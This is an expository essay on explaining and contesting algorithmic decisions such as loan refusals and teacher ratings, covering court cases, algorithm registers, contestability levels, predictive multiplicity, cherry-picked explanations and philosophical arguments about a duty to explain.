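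Kroll and colleagues' methods could supply the fourth. Loi and colleagues treat consistency as only a minimum, because an employer can consistently apply a discriminatory rule, such as filtering job candidates by home address.

They illustrate the idea with a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. Its goals are to prevent attacks, treat people fairly and avoid turning away too many fans. In translating these goals, developers might treat admitting a terrorist and turning away a fan as equally bad, and train the system to be right as often as possible. Security experts could object, because if one of 50,000 spectators is a terrorist, a system that lets everybody in is right 99.998% of the time. An explanation of why the system stopped one particular fan would not expose this problem.

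The invented lender makes a similar choice when it decides what counts as repaying. Repaying could mean never falling more than 90 days behind, or paying everything back in the end. Someone who falls further behind than that during an illness but later clears the whole debt counts as having repaid only under the second definition. The choice affects what the model learns, but it doesn't appear in the formula or the refusal letter.

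Publishing performance figures also lets outsiders question them. The 12% in the lender's letter covers only people who received loans in the past, since the lender cannot know whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the old lending rules were harsh on newcomers to a town, few of them would be in the test, and the true rate of mistaken refusals among them could be much higher.

Design publicity comes closer than the points table to answering the person who asked what their flat had to do with their finances. A lender could report how much less accurately its model predicts repayment without the address. If the difference were tiny, the lender would struggle to defend giving someone 38 extra points for not moving home. Loi and colleagues want organisations to state their choices openly enough for others to criticise and revise them, though they do not expect any justification to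 convince everyone. This openness is more useful to regulators, journalists and campaigners than to a borrower who needs a loan this month.

### The Houston teachers' case

Sometimes people cannot use a fair procedure without technical access. From 2011 the Houston Independent School District in Texas rated teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which compared their students' progress on standardised tests with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software called EVAAS. For several years the scores and other measures of student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

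Under Texas law, a teacher facing dismissal could bring a representative, hear the evidence, cross-examine witnesses, present their own evidence to a hearing examiner and address the school board. The district also gave teachers a general description of the method, instructions for reading their reports and a list of the students linked to them. Compared with what most refused borrowers receive, this was an excellent explanation of the procedure.

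No teacher could check a score, because SAS treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district. The district did not verify the scores or hire anyone else to do so, and it conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. An expert for the teachers could not reproduce them either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher had.

Errors were also hard to correct. The district told teachers that recalculating one score would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other teachers' results. A teacher would therefore have needed the data behind all the scores to verify one.

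The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. In May 2017 the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed their claim about unfair procedure to go to trial (*Amended Summary Judgment Opinion*, 2017). The court relied on an earlier case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers over drug tests after the laboratory's urine samples had been destroyed. The controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director, but an appeals court held that they also needed a chance to test the samples themselves. The Houston judge reasoned that teachers likewise needed a way to test their scores.

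The district argued that the score was only one factor in the decision, much as the Wisconsin court had reasoned about Eric Loomis. The judge did not believe that a hearing officer could freely disregard the number the district used to identify ineffective teachers. The judge held that an agency that could not reconcile a secret algorithm with a fair hearing should stop using it for dismissals, but did not order SAS to reveal its secrets.

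The court counted a score as accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly, by its own method and from the right data, even if that method didn't measure good teaching. The judge rejected the teachers' claim that using the scores was irrational, because the US Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The teachers won only the chance to argue about the calculation.

The case never reached trial. In October 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not independently test or challenge, according to a union press release that Ravitch (2017) reproduced. The American Federation of Teachers said the agreement ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

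A zero-knowledge proof might have met part of that standard by showing that SAS had run the same program for every teacher. But someone would still have needed access to the data to check whether the district had linked the right students to each teacher.

### Public algorithm registers

The Houston teachers knew that a score existed, but people often do not know that a public body is using software to make decisions about them. Some governments therefore publish registers of these systems. A register entry can give the public a short explanation of the procedure.

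Such registers are still far from universal. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability*, cite a survey of 36 countries by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Of these, 35 used AI somewhere in government, but only three had a mandatory register of uses and ten had a voluntary one. Germany has at least five separate initiatives but no federal register, according to Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*. Since February 2025, Australian government bodies have had to publish statements about their use of AI, but many are uninformative or hard to find, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

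The UK requires central government departments to record their algorithmic tools. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets departments leave out information that could harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a system. By early 2026 the register had 125 records. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that these cover all the relevant tools that departments had identified by March 2025. The target did not include the public bodies attached to those departments, and the count excludes any tool that a department failed to identify.

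Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from registers and catalogues covering 72 countries. They looked for 23 kinds of information and found that nearly all the registers had the basics, such as the system's name and the organisation responsible. The information that someone would need to challenge a decision was much rarer:

| Information the register asks for | Registers that ask |
|---|---|
| Risks | Netherlands, United States |
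| Legal basis | France, Netherlands |
| External evaluation | France, United States |
| How to appeal | United States |

Agencies do not always provide the information they are asked for. The US inventory has fields for 21 of the 23 kinds of information, more than any other, but on average agencies filled in only 55% of them and often left the appeals field blank. Argentina's records are 100% complete, but its register has fields for only five of the 23. A high completion rate can therefore simply mean that a government asked easy questions.

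Missing systems are also hard to identify. The Dutch national register has 1,507 records, and a European catalogue lists 168 Dutch systems, but Das and Guha could match only nine systems across the two. Some of the others may be the same systems under different names, so the few matches do not prove that the register omits them, but readers cannot safely treat either list as complete.

### When procedure becomes paperwork

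A critic might say that explaining the procedure lets organisations look responsible while using a bad model. A committee approves the model, someone fills in the forms, an official signs off each decision, and anyone who complains receives a description of the safeguards.

A study of one Dutch city gives the criticism some support. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined the city's register entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies written legal rules, so it lacks the complexity of a learned model. The researchers worked with eight people from the city, civil society organisations and the offices of ombudsmen, who investigate citizens' complaints.

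The register reported the city's assessments of the tool's effects on fundamental rights and data protection only as "FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes". Readers could not learn who had carried them out, when, or what they had found. The entry also stressed that caseworkers made the final decision, but did not indicate whether they had the time or freedom to disagree with Avola. One ombudsman's employee said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

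The city then let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, and they found no evidence of violations. But the form's answer to how the city measured Avola's errors was that errors happened but were too marginal to quantify. Someone who had filed a freedom of information request would have had little to use in an appeal or a lawsuit.

This is one tool in one city, and de Troya and colleagues attribute the thin answers to a probable lack of staff and expertise, not bad faith. They also cite research suggesting that filling in a register can be worthwhile even when an organisation does it only to comply, because it must find out which systems it has and who looks after them. The organisation gains this knowledge even if no citizen reads the entry.

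Readers can more easily tell when a procedure was only paperwork if the explanation includes results. A city can truthfully write "Yes" next to an assessment whatever the assessment found. If a lender reports refusing 12% of past borrowers who repaid, critics can compare that figure with other lenders' and check it against the lender's records.

A procedural explanation can include test results and still miss a dangerous flaw in the model. A hospital could have honestly documented the pneumonia model's purpose, data, approval and excellent test scores without revealing its dangerous rule, which rated asthma patients as low-risk. A good procedural explanation should therefore identify who outside the development team examined the model itself, what access they had, and what the organisation changed as a result.

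## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Suppose the refused applicant learns that someone with no missed payments would have got the loan. This is useful advice for the future if the lender's records are right, but if both missed payments belong to another customer with the same name, it is a reason to complain today. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts the decision and wants a better one next time, while one who contests the decision believes it was a mistake and wants the lender to reverse it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, therefore describe recourse as forward-looking and contestability as backward-looking.

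Researchers often promote explanations as a way to help people both contest decisions and seek recourse, but most of the technical work concerns recourse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, attribute this partly to the lack of a precise definition of contestability, and propose one. They conclude that common kinds of explanation cannot show that a particular decision was wrong, but that other evidence sometimes can.

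### What counts as a wrong decision?

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision-maker's own aims. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and they do not ask whether it should have other aims or take more risks. They distinguish three decisions about the same person:

- The *normatively correct* decision is to approve the loan if this person would in fact repay it, and otherwise to refuse.
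- The *epistemically correct* decision is to approve the loan if people with this person's true features are likely enough to repay, given the threshold the lender has chosen.
- The *actual* decision depends on the features in the lender's records and on the model's estimate of the probability, either of which may be wrong.

Suppose a lender requires more than a 90% chance of repayment, and 80 of every 100 people with an applicant's features would repay. Refusing all 100 is epistemically correct because an 80% chance is below the threshold, but it is normatively incorrect for the 80 who would have repaid. Those 80 could object that the threshold is too strict, but not that the lender misapplied it.

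These definitions lead to four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for reversing a refusal at the top.

| Level | What is wrong | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would repay | A relevant fact the model did not use |
| Epistemic contestability | The person's true features do not warrant the refusal | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
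| "Somewhere" contestability | The model gives a wrong decision for this person or someone similar | A counterfactual or Anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for this person or someone similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Only the top two levels concern the applicant's own case. Most models make some errors, so finding one in a similar case is a weak reason to reverse a particular refusal.

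### Why explanations reveal only errors nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues work out what follows when an explanation conflicts with a person's intuition. They assume the intuition is correct, which is the best case for judging a model by intuition.

A model trained on German credit data refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. The applicant might object that two such similar applications deserve the same decision. If that is right, the model must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be approving the larger loan, in which case the lender should refuse both.

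Suppose the only feature of each applicant is their true probability of repaying, and the lender should approve everyone at 0.5 or above and refuse the rest. Its faulty model instead approves only people above 0.25 and no higher than 0.75. It refuses someone at 0.2, who then learns that 0.26 would have been enough. This person has found a real mistake, since the model should not approve people at 0.26, but their own refusal was correct.

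Similar people also don't always deserve the same decision. Any threshold separates some people who are almost identical, sometimes for a good reason. For example, a lender may approve an 18-year-old but reject a 17-year-old who cannot legally take out a loan.

LIME, which approximates a model near one case with a weighted sum, supports an even weaker conclusion. For the same German applicant, it gave the size of the loan a positive weight, meaning that asking for more money improved the chance of approval. Most people would expect the opposite. If they are right and LIME's approximation is close enough, some of the model's estimates for similar applicants must be wrong, because correct estimates would not rise with the size of the loan.

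Wrong estimates can still produce correct decisions. In the artificial example, the model estimates an 80% chance of repayment for someone at 0.6 and a 60% chance for someone at 0.7. The estimates fall when they should rise, and LIME would reveal this. But the lender correctly approves both people.

An Anchor is a set of conditions under which a model almost always makes the same decision about similar cases. In the German data, one model refused all 83 past borrowers who had certain types of current account and wanted to borrow for more than 31 months. Suppose a loan officer knows that a certain level of savings is reason enough to approve a loan of that length. Then the model was wrong about the ten of those borrowers who had such savings. An applicant without such savings learns nothing from this about whether their own refusal was wrong, and an applicant who has them does not need the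 Anchor, because the officer's rule already shows that the refusal was wrong.

These results concern what an explanation can prove. An error in a similar case may still make it more likely that refusing the applicant was a mistake. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and define contestability by the lower standard. The German applicant who could have got a loan by asking for more money has not shown that the refusal was wrong, but has given the lender good reason to review the case.

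### Wrong data

If both missed payments belong to someone else, the applicant's true score is 32, above the threshold of 25, so the lender should approve the loan if it follows its own formula. The lender could reply that the formula might be wrong, but that would cast doubt on all its other decisions too.

To make this case, the applicant has to see the recorded data, prove it is wrong and find out whether correcting it changes the result. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend letting people see their data and run the model with corrected values.

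A counterfactual explanation might not help. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that an income of €39,000 would have been enough, and the applicant would never learn about the missed payments. Huang and Grote give a similar example in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. She would notice the error if the explanation gave a target ratio that she already met. But there may be many true counterfactuals, and the bank might give her a different one. Huang and Grote argue that it is easier and more reliable for the bank to ask applicants to confirm their records.

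### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose the lender could have used another formula that is equally accurate overall, but takes off four points for each missed payment instead of eight and has a passing score of 20. The applicant would score 30 − 8 + 2 = 24 points and get the loan. The refusal then depends on which of two equally accurate formulas the lender happened to choose.

Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. It can arise from deliberate choices, such as the type of model, or from arbitrary ones, such as the random numbers a training program starts with. Freiesleben and colleagues use it to estimate how often a lender's way of building models would misjudge a particular person:

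> P(wrong decision) ≥ min{P(approve), P(refuse)}

The probabilities describe the models that the same data and selection process could have produced. Suppose the lender trains 100 models, randomly varying its choices each time, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. At least 30 of the models are wrong, because 30 are wrong if the correct decision is to refuse and 70 are wrong if it is to approve.

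The two loan formulas cannot provide such an estimate, because it requires a random sample of models. Applicants who could pick their own comparison models might keep searching until they found one that approved them. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want lenders to select the models without looking at the applicant's features, and to tell each applicant how much the models disagree about their case.

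Even with a proper sample, the bound cannot show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right, because the smaller of the two shares can never exceed half. In the example, the lender's model may be one of 70 that correctly refuse. If all 100 models agreed, they could still share the same mistake. Disagreement is therefore a better reason to review a refusal carefully than to reverse it automatically, unless the lender has decided to give applicants the benefit of the doubt.

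Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, examined a policy of that kind that gives each prisoner the lowest risk score from a set of similarly accurate models, and found it effective against arbitrary differences. A lender that did the same would approve more people, and some of the extra borrowers would probably not repay.

Singh and Castillo also found that having many similarly accurate models does not necessarily lead to severe disagreement about individuals. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research in which models disagreed most about people near the threshold, and the disagreement disproportionately affected minority groups. Lenders could measure how much models disagree about each applicant, using methods such as those proposed in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual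 performance within the AI Act* (2026), to find the cases that most need a second look.

A human reviewer might reduce the effect of these differences on the decision or leave it unchanged. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that earlier research generally did not test this. It does so in college admissions by randomly choosing which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer sees, then checking whether the choice affects the outcome.

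### Facts the model never saw

Suppose the applicant's records are correct, but the applicant also has €40,000 in savings at another bank. The formula does not use savings, so it has calculated the score correctly. The savings may still be a good reason to expect repayment. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact *overruling evidence* if considering it would change the epistemically correct decision. Human decision-makers can consider such facts as they come up. In the paper's example, a professor accuses a student of cheating, then looks at her handwritten notes and early drafts.

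Nobody can observe in advance whether a loan will be repaid, so overruling evidence is often the closest anyone can get to showing that a refusal was normatively wrong. The argument rests on the principle that people should base their beliefs on all available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues support it with a proof that additional evidence, used in the best possible way, does not increase the expected number of mistakes.

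The proof works for a threshold of 50%, but for stricter lenders the mistakes must be weighted. Suppose 182 of 200 similar applicants would repay, and a lender with a 90% threshold approves them all, making 18 mistakes. New evidence then divides them into two groups of 100, of whom 93 and 89 would repay. The lender now refuses the second group and makes 96 mistakes: seven unpaid loans and 89 wrong refusals. But a 90% threshold makes sense only if an unpaid loan is about nine times as bad as a wrong refusal. If each unpaid loan counts nine times, the weighted total falls from 162 to 152. Better evidence helps the lender achieve its own aims, but it may not reduce the number of people the lender wrongly refuses.

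Such evidence is also hard to use. The lender may have no data on how savings affect repayment, so the applicant has to argue that their savings matter enough to change the result. Applicants choose what to submit and will usually leave out facts that count against them, so a fair reviewer would have to ask about other debts as well as savings.

An explanation can help someone find the fact they need to challenge a decision. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital's model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, a vegan, but would not have done so if he ate meat. The pattern may hold for most people, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual about eating meat shows him which assumption to challenge, and his diagnosis gives him grounds to do so. He would need to know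 a fair amount of medicine to make the connection.

### Discrimination

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside. By their definitions, a model that used an applicant's sex to make more accurate predictions could be epistemically correct. Huang and Grote include discrimination among the grounds for contesting a decision. Counterfactuals can be most powerful when the ground is discrimination.

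A job applicant who learns that they would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else unchanged, has evidence about their own rejection and not just about a similar case. The employer may have no legitimate reason to treat race as relevant, however accurate the model is.

Other cases require more evidence. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs and did badly on the personality tests that employers used to screen applicants. A counterfactual could confirm that the tests led to his rejection, but he would also have to show that his illness affected his answers and was not relevant to how well he could do the work.

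Software that generates advice on recourse is unlikely to produce the counterfactuals that applicants who suspect discrimination need. It looks for things people can change, whereas discrimination usually involves things they cannot, such as race or age. Checking one feature at a time may not be enough. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. With five suspect features, there are 31 combinations to check.

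### When the lender chooses the explanation

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the lender's and the applicant's aims are aligned, so a lender that wants to approve reliable borrowers will welcome proof that it has refused one. Huang and Grote assume that the two sides' interests conflict, since a lender may not want an applicant to find a mistake that could damage the lender's reputation or lead to a lawsuit.

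*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) centres on the conflict of interest between those who explain a decision and those who may want to challenge it. An engineer debugging a model wants the most revealing explanation available, but a bank facing a dissatisfied customer has a reason to prefer one that is hard to challenge. The bank usually has several explanations to choose from.

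They argue that a complex model generally has no single true reason for a decision. They applied four explanation methods to the same prediction about one person's income. SHAP gave a lot of weight to the first of twelve features, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth feature highest. The bank can also adjust a method's settings, choose the group it compares the person with, or alter the model in ways that hardly affect its accuracy. With the simple loan formula, changing the comparison group was enough to make either missed payments or the address the largest factor.

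Such disagreements are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, where the median correlation between their feature rankings was below 0.5. It also argues that many of these methods should not be expected to agree because they calculate different quantities. Analysts should first check that they are explaining the same output with the same baseline. This is good advice for an engineer, but it does not stop a lender from picking the method it likes best.

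Changing the model can also change the explanation without changing the decision. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models whose predictions agree and finds that the same attribution method can explain them differently. For example, both loan formulas would refuse someone with an income of €20,000, two missed payments and one year at their address. The missed payments lower this person's score by 16 points under one formula and by eight under the other.

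Counterfactuals give the lender similar freedom. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender called Bob who tells Alice that she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob claims to prefer explanations that change as few features as possible, but he gives Alice the one that changes two features to hide the role of gender.

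Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could catch this kind of selection, using real data and explanations chosen to avoid mentioning sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the code and the stated rule for choosing explanations. When the rule was to pick the closest counterfactual, the auditor could see the deception because closer counterfactuals existed. When the rule was to change the fewest features, none of the first ten cases revealed the deception, but eight of the first 100 did.

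Ordinary quality measures are little help in detecting selective explanations, because random variation in how software searches for counterfactuals can affect the scores more than selection does. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the explanations that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones. A dishonest lender can also look at the options first, then announce a respectable rule that picks the one it wants. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators and industries fix the procedure in advance. This would limit the lender's choices, but it could still miss the counterfactual that a particular person needs.

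Developers can even make a discriminatory model look fair. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases that often don't resemble real people, and researchers have built models that discriminate on real data but behave harmlessly on the artificial cases. Developers can also explain a model with a fairer imitation that makes nearly the same predictions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that this kind of deception is possible even when everyone can see the predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

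Some tests can detect explanations that have been manipulated in known ways. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) recreated an attack that hides discrimination, and the correct explanation scored higher than the manipulated ones on its quality measure every time. This is encouraging for auditors, but other attacks might still succeed. Bordt and colleagues prefer to test the decisions directly or, where nobody should have to trust the lender's choice of explanation, to require models that people can read.

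### Letting people test the model

Huang and Grote propose letting people submit a limited number of their own counterfactuals. A rejected job applicant could ask whether the decision would change with a different test score, a different race, or both, without relying on the employer to offer the right comparison. People often do not know which facts about themselves matter, so a case worker with legal and technical knowledge could suggest what to try.

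*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sets out a similar scheme in more detail. After an unfavourable decision, people could run up to 50 queries on the same version of the model that made it. In one example, a hiring system rejects Maria, aged 58, with a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, though Maria would not automatically get the job.

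Stewart also reviewed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. In the cases that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, compared with one of 11 for people without it. When people had access, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to the outcome. All four cases in which people had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed.

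These figures do not show that access causes people to win. People with strong cases are more likely to reach court and to obtain evidence, as Stewart acknowledges. A single researcher also classified all the cases. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such claims would probably have helped them win anyway.

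Letting outsiders query a model has risks too, because they could use the answers to copy it or infer private information about people in its training data. Limiting the number of queries reduces these risks for complex models but does much less for simple ones. An applicant who knew that the lender used a weighted sum and already had their own score could recover the whole formula with three more queries.

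People might also use what they learn to game the system, and Huang and Grote warn that those already well off may be best able to. Organisations could cheat too, by making a model behave better when it detects a test, as in emissions fraud. Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators and records of whether the system handles test queries differently from real applications.

These measures cost money, because the lender may need to train extra models, hire case workers and read whatever evidence applicants send. Critics also argue that such demands hold software to a higher standard than human decision-makers, who rarely let anyone rerun a decision 50 times. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation cannot support people who want to contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate them. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable. The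 objection about cost is weakest for wrong data, because letting applicants check their records is cheap and can expose errors that no explanation of the model would reveal.

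## Is anyone morally owed an explanation if the system is accurate?

Explanations take time and money, and requiring them may mean using a less accurate model. Some philosophers therefore deny that organisations have a general duty to explain what their AI systems do. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, interprets their view as relying on the idea that a procedure is just if it leads to the right result often enough. Criminal trials are the usual example, since people accept the verdict of a fair trial even though courts sometimes get it wrong. On this view, if an opaque system makes fewer mistakes than the people or simpler models it replaces, refusing to use it harms the people that explanations were meant to help.

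### The case for relying on accuracy

The philosopher Alex London applies this reasoning to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have long used lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons used to prefer radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning. Clinical trials later showed that this theory was false. London concludes that where doctors know little about causes, they should choose between systems by testing their accuracy. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence that they bring patients other benefits.

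If 1,000 people in a screening programme have a treatable cancer, an opaque system that detects 92% of cases misses 80 of them. A more readable system that detects 89% misses 110, and the extra 30 would be entitled to ask what they got in return for the lower accuracy. But this argument for the opaque system works only if it is more accurate. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and on the pneumonia data a readable model did as well as the complex one. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against London's charge.

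London also responds to the case of the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Its predictions were right about patients who received the usual care, but using them to decide whom to admit would have been a mistake. London thinks hospitals should test a system for the exact use they intend and restrict it to that use. This is convincing, but someone still had to notice that the records did not suit the purpose, and people in that project noticed because they could read the model's rule about asthma. A clinical trial could also have revealed the danger, but it might have harmed the patients with asthma who took part.

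In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue more generally that doctors have good reason to believe a system's results if it is reliable, even if they don't follow its calculation. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Four kinds of evidence can show that it is reliable: comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, checks that the results do not depend on quirks of the model, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

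They add that explaining a complex model only moves the problem, because the explanation usually comes from a second algorithm and the doctor cannot see whether it represents the first correctly. This worry is fair for heatmaps but does not apply to a model simple enough to read, such as the loan formula. By the same reasoning, doctors could also trust an explanation method that had passed its own reliability tests.

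Buijsman counts Durán and Jongsma among those who think reliability is enough to justify using an opaque system, but they conclude only that reliability justifies believing a result, which they call "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on it. In one of their examples, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both doctors believe the prediction and put safety first. Either could give the baby's parents a good explanation of their choice, even if nobody could explain the algorithm.

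The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people can get what they want from explanations in other ways. In Buijsman's account, Krishnan considers three aims:

- Justifying belief in a result, for which reliability is enough.
- Preventing discrimination, for which people can compare outcomes across groups and use known methods of reducing bias.
- Reconciling a system's output with a person's own judgement, for which it is enough to know which features the system considered.

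The second answer has some merit, since ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests without having the formula. But such a comparison needs thousands of records, which someone contesting their own refusal is unlikely to have. The third answer seems weaker, because a loan officer can see from a list of features that the score doesn't include an applicant's savings, but not whether the savings make up for a score that is nine points too low.

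### Do people explain themselves any better?

Critics of a duty to explain often allege a double standard. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the assumptions that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. People usually accept a loan officer's stated reasons, even though the officer cannot describe what happened in their own brain and may have thought of those reasons only afterwards.

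This is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete account of a model's calculations. It does not show that the officer owes no reasons, because giving reasons has other uses besides describing how someone thought. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identify four purposes that it serves in law:

- making decisions better and more just
- giving people a fair chance to challenge them
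- respecting both the person deciding and the person affected as autonomous people
- strengthening the decision-maker's authority.

Much of the value of requiring an explanation comes from the pressure it puts on the person deciding. Officials who know that they must justify a decision have a reason to take more care over it. Stating a reason also usually commits them to applying it in other cases. A loan officer who writes that two missed payments are too many will find it awkward to approve the next applicant with three. The reason can have this effect even if it is an imperfect account of the officer's thinking.

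Software is not subject to that pressure, and listing the most important features afterwards does not make a model's calculation more careful. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explaining a model to the people it affects fails at the first three purposes, or is unsuited to them, but serves the fourth very well. They consider this dangerous, because a persuasive explanation could make people accept a decision without improving it.

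Their conclusion seems too sweeping for simple models. An applicant who has the loan formula can use it to challenge a refusal. An organisation can also require the people behind a model to justify their choices. If a credit committee had to publish its reasons for counting years at an address, for example, it might think harder about whether to count them.

### Who owes an explanation to whom?

Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanations on *informed self-advocacy*, people's ability to look after their own interests within the institutions that govern their lives. As Buijsman presents it, this includes planning how to achieve one's goals under the rules and holding someone accountable for mistakes or unfairness. People cannot do either properly without knowing how the rules apply to them, so institutions that make important decisions about them owe them an explanation.

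This duty is owed to decision subjects and requires both kinds of explanation. The refused borrower needs technical information to plan a new application, and also needs procedural information to complain about the refusal. The general account of a system's goals and performance that design publicity requires would help people protest against the system as a whole. Buijsman points out that it would be much less useful to someone challenging an individual decision.

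Vredenburgh's argument still applies when the system is accurate, because people have an interest in influencing what happens to them even when the result would have been the same. Others make similar arguments about personal autonomy, including in medicine. Durán and Jongsma reply that patients lose autonomy when a system leaves them only one treatment, whether or not the system is opaque. A doctor can discuss several treatments and their risks without explaining how the algorithm ranked them. Such a discussion preserves autonomy when the person affected makes the final choice. A refused borrower has no options to discuss with the lender, so the case for a duty to explain is stronger for lending decisions like this.

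Seth Lazar argues that those who hold power through AI systems owe citizens explanations even if the systems produce the best possible results, much as a benevolent ruler would still need a right to rule. In his view, AI systems create new relations of power and intensify old ones, and those who hold that power must have proper authority and use legitimate procedures. Otherwise they threaten individual liberty, equality between people and a community's ability to govern itself.

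For this purpose, citizens mostly need procedural information: who authorised a system, for what use and within what limits, and who can stop it. They also need some technical information, because they cannot tell whether an employment service is using the rule that parliament approved unless someone independent can examine the model. They do not each need an explanation of every score. The argument applies most clearly to governments, but a large credit bureau such as SCHUFA also has considerable power over people. It is harder to apply to a small lender with many competitors.

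The philosophers Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that decision-makers owe the people they judge proper consideration, and that relying on an opaque system can violate this duty. A loan officer who confirms a refusal only because the score is 16 has arguably not considered whether the facts about this applicant justify refusing the loan. The officer needs to know what the score reflects to do that.

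Here the officer owes the applicant consideration, but the officer is the one who needs the technical explanation, which the applicant might never see. A procedural explanation could tell the applicant whether the officer had the time and authority to consider the case, but it would not help the officer consider it. Someone who favours relying on accuracy could answer that an accurate score is good evidence about the applicant, and that taking it seriously is a form of consideration. That is reasonable in routine cases, but knowing that a system is right 90% of the time does not help an officer recognise the cases it gets wrong.

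### When accurate systems lead to poor decisions

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only results matter. People still need to look at the final decisions, and in high-stakes settings a human usually reviews the system's advice before a decision is made. If reviewers ignore good advice or follow bad advice, an accurate system may not improve the results.

One of his main examples is an experiment by Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), reported in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They asked 199 people to judge 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw the system's verdict and could then change their answer. About half also saw a LIME explanation, which highlighted the words that had influenced the verdict.

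| | No explanation | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Correct after the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Switched when they were wrong and the advice was right | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the advice was wrong | 71.9% | 69.5% |

Buijsman writes that the system was 86% accurate and that people who saw its advice without explanations still did slightly worse, because they stuck to their own answers in 72% of disagreements. This misreads the experiment. The system was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers deliberately chose eight reviews it got right and eight it got wrong. Anyone who always followed its advice would have scored 50%, less than the average participant scored alone. The 72% covers only cases in which participants were right and the system was wrong, so they were correct to keep their answers.

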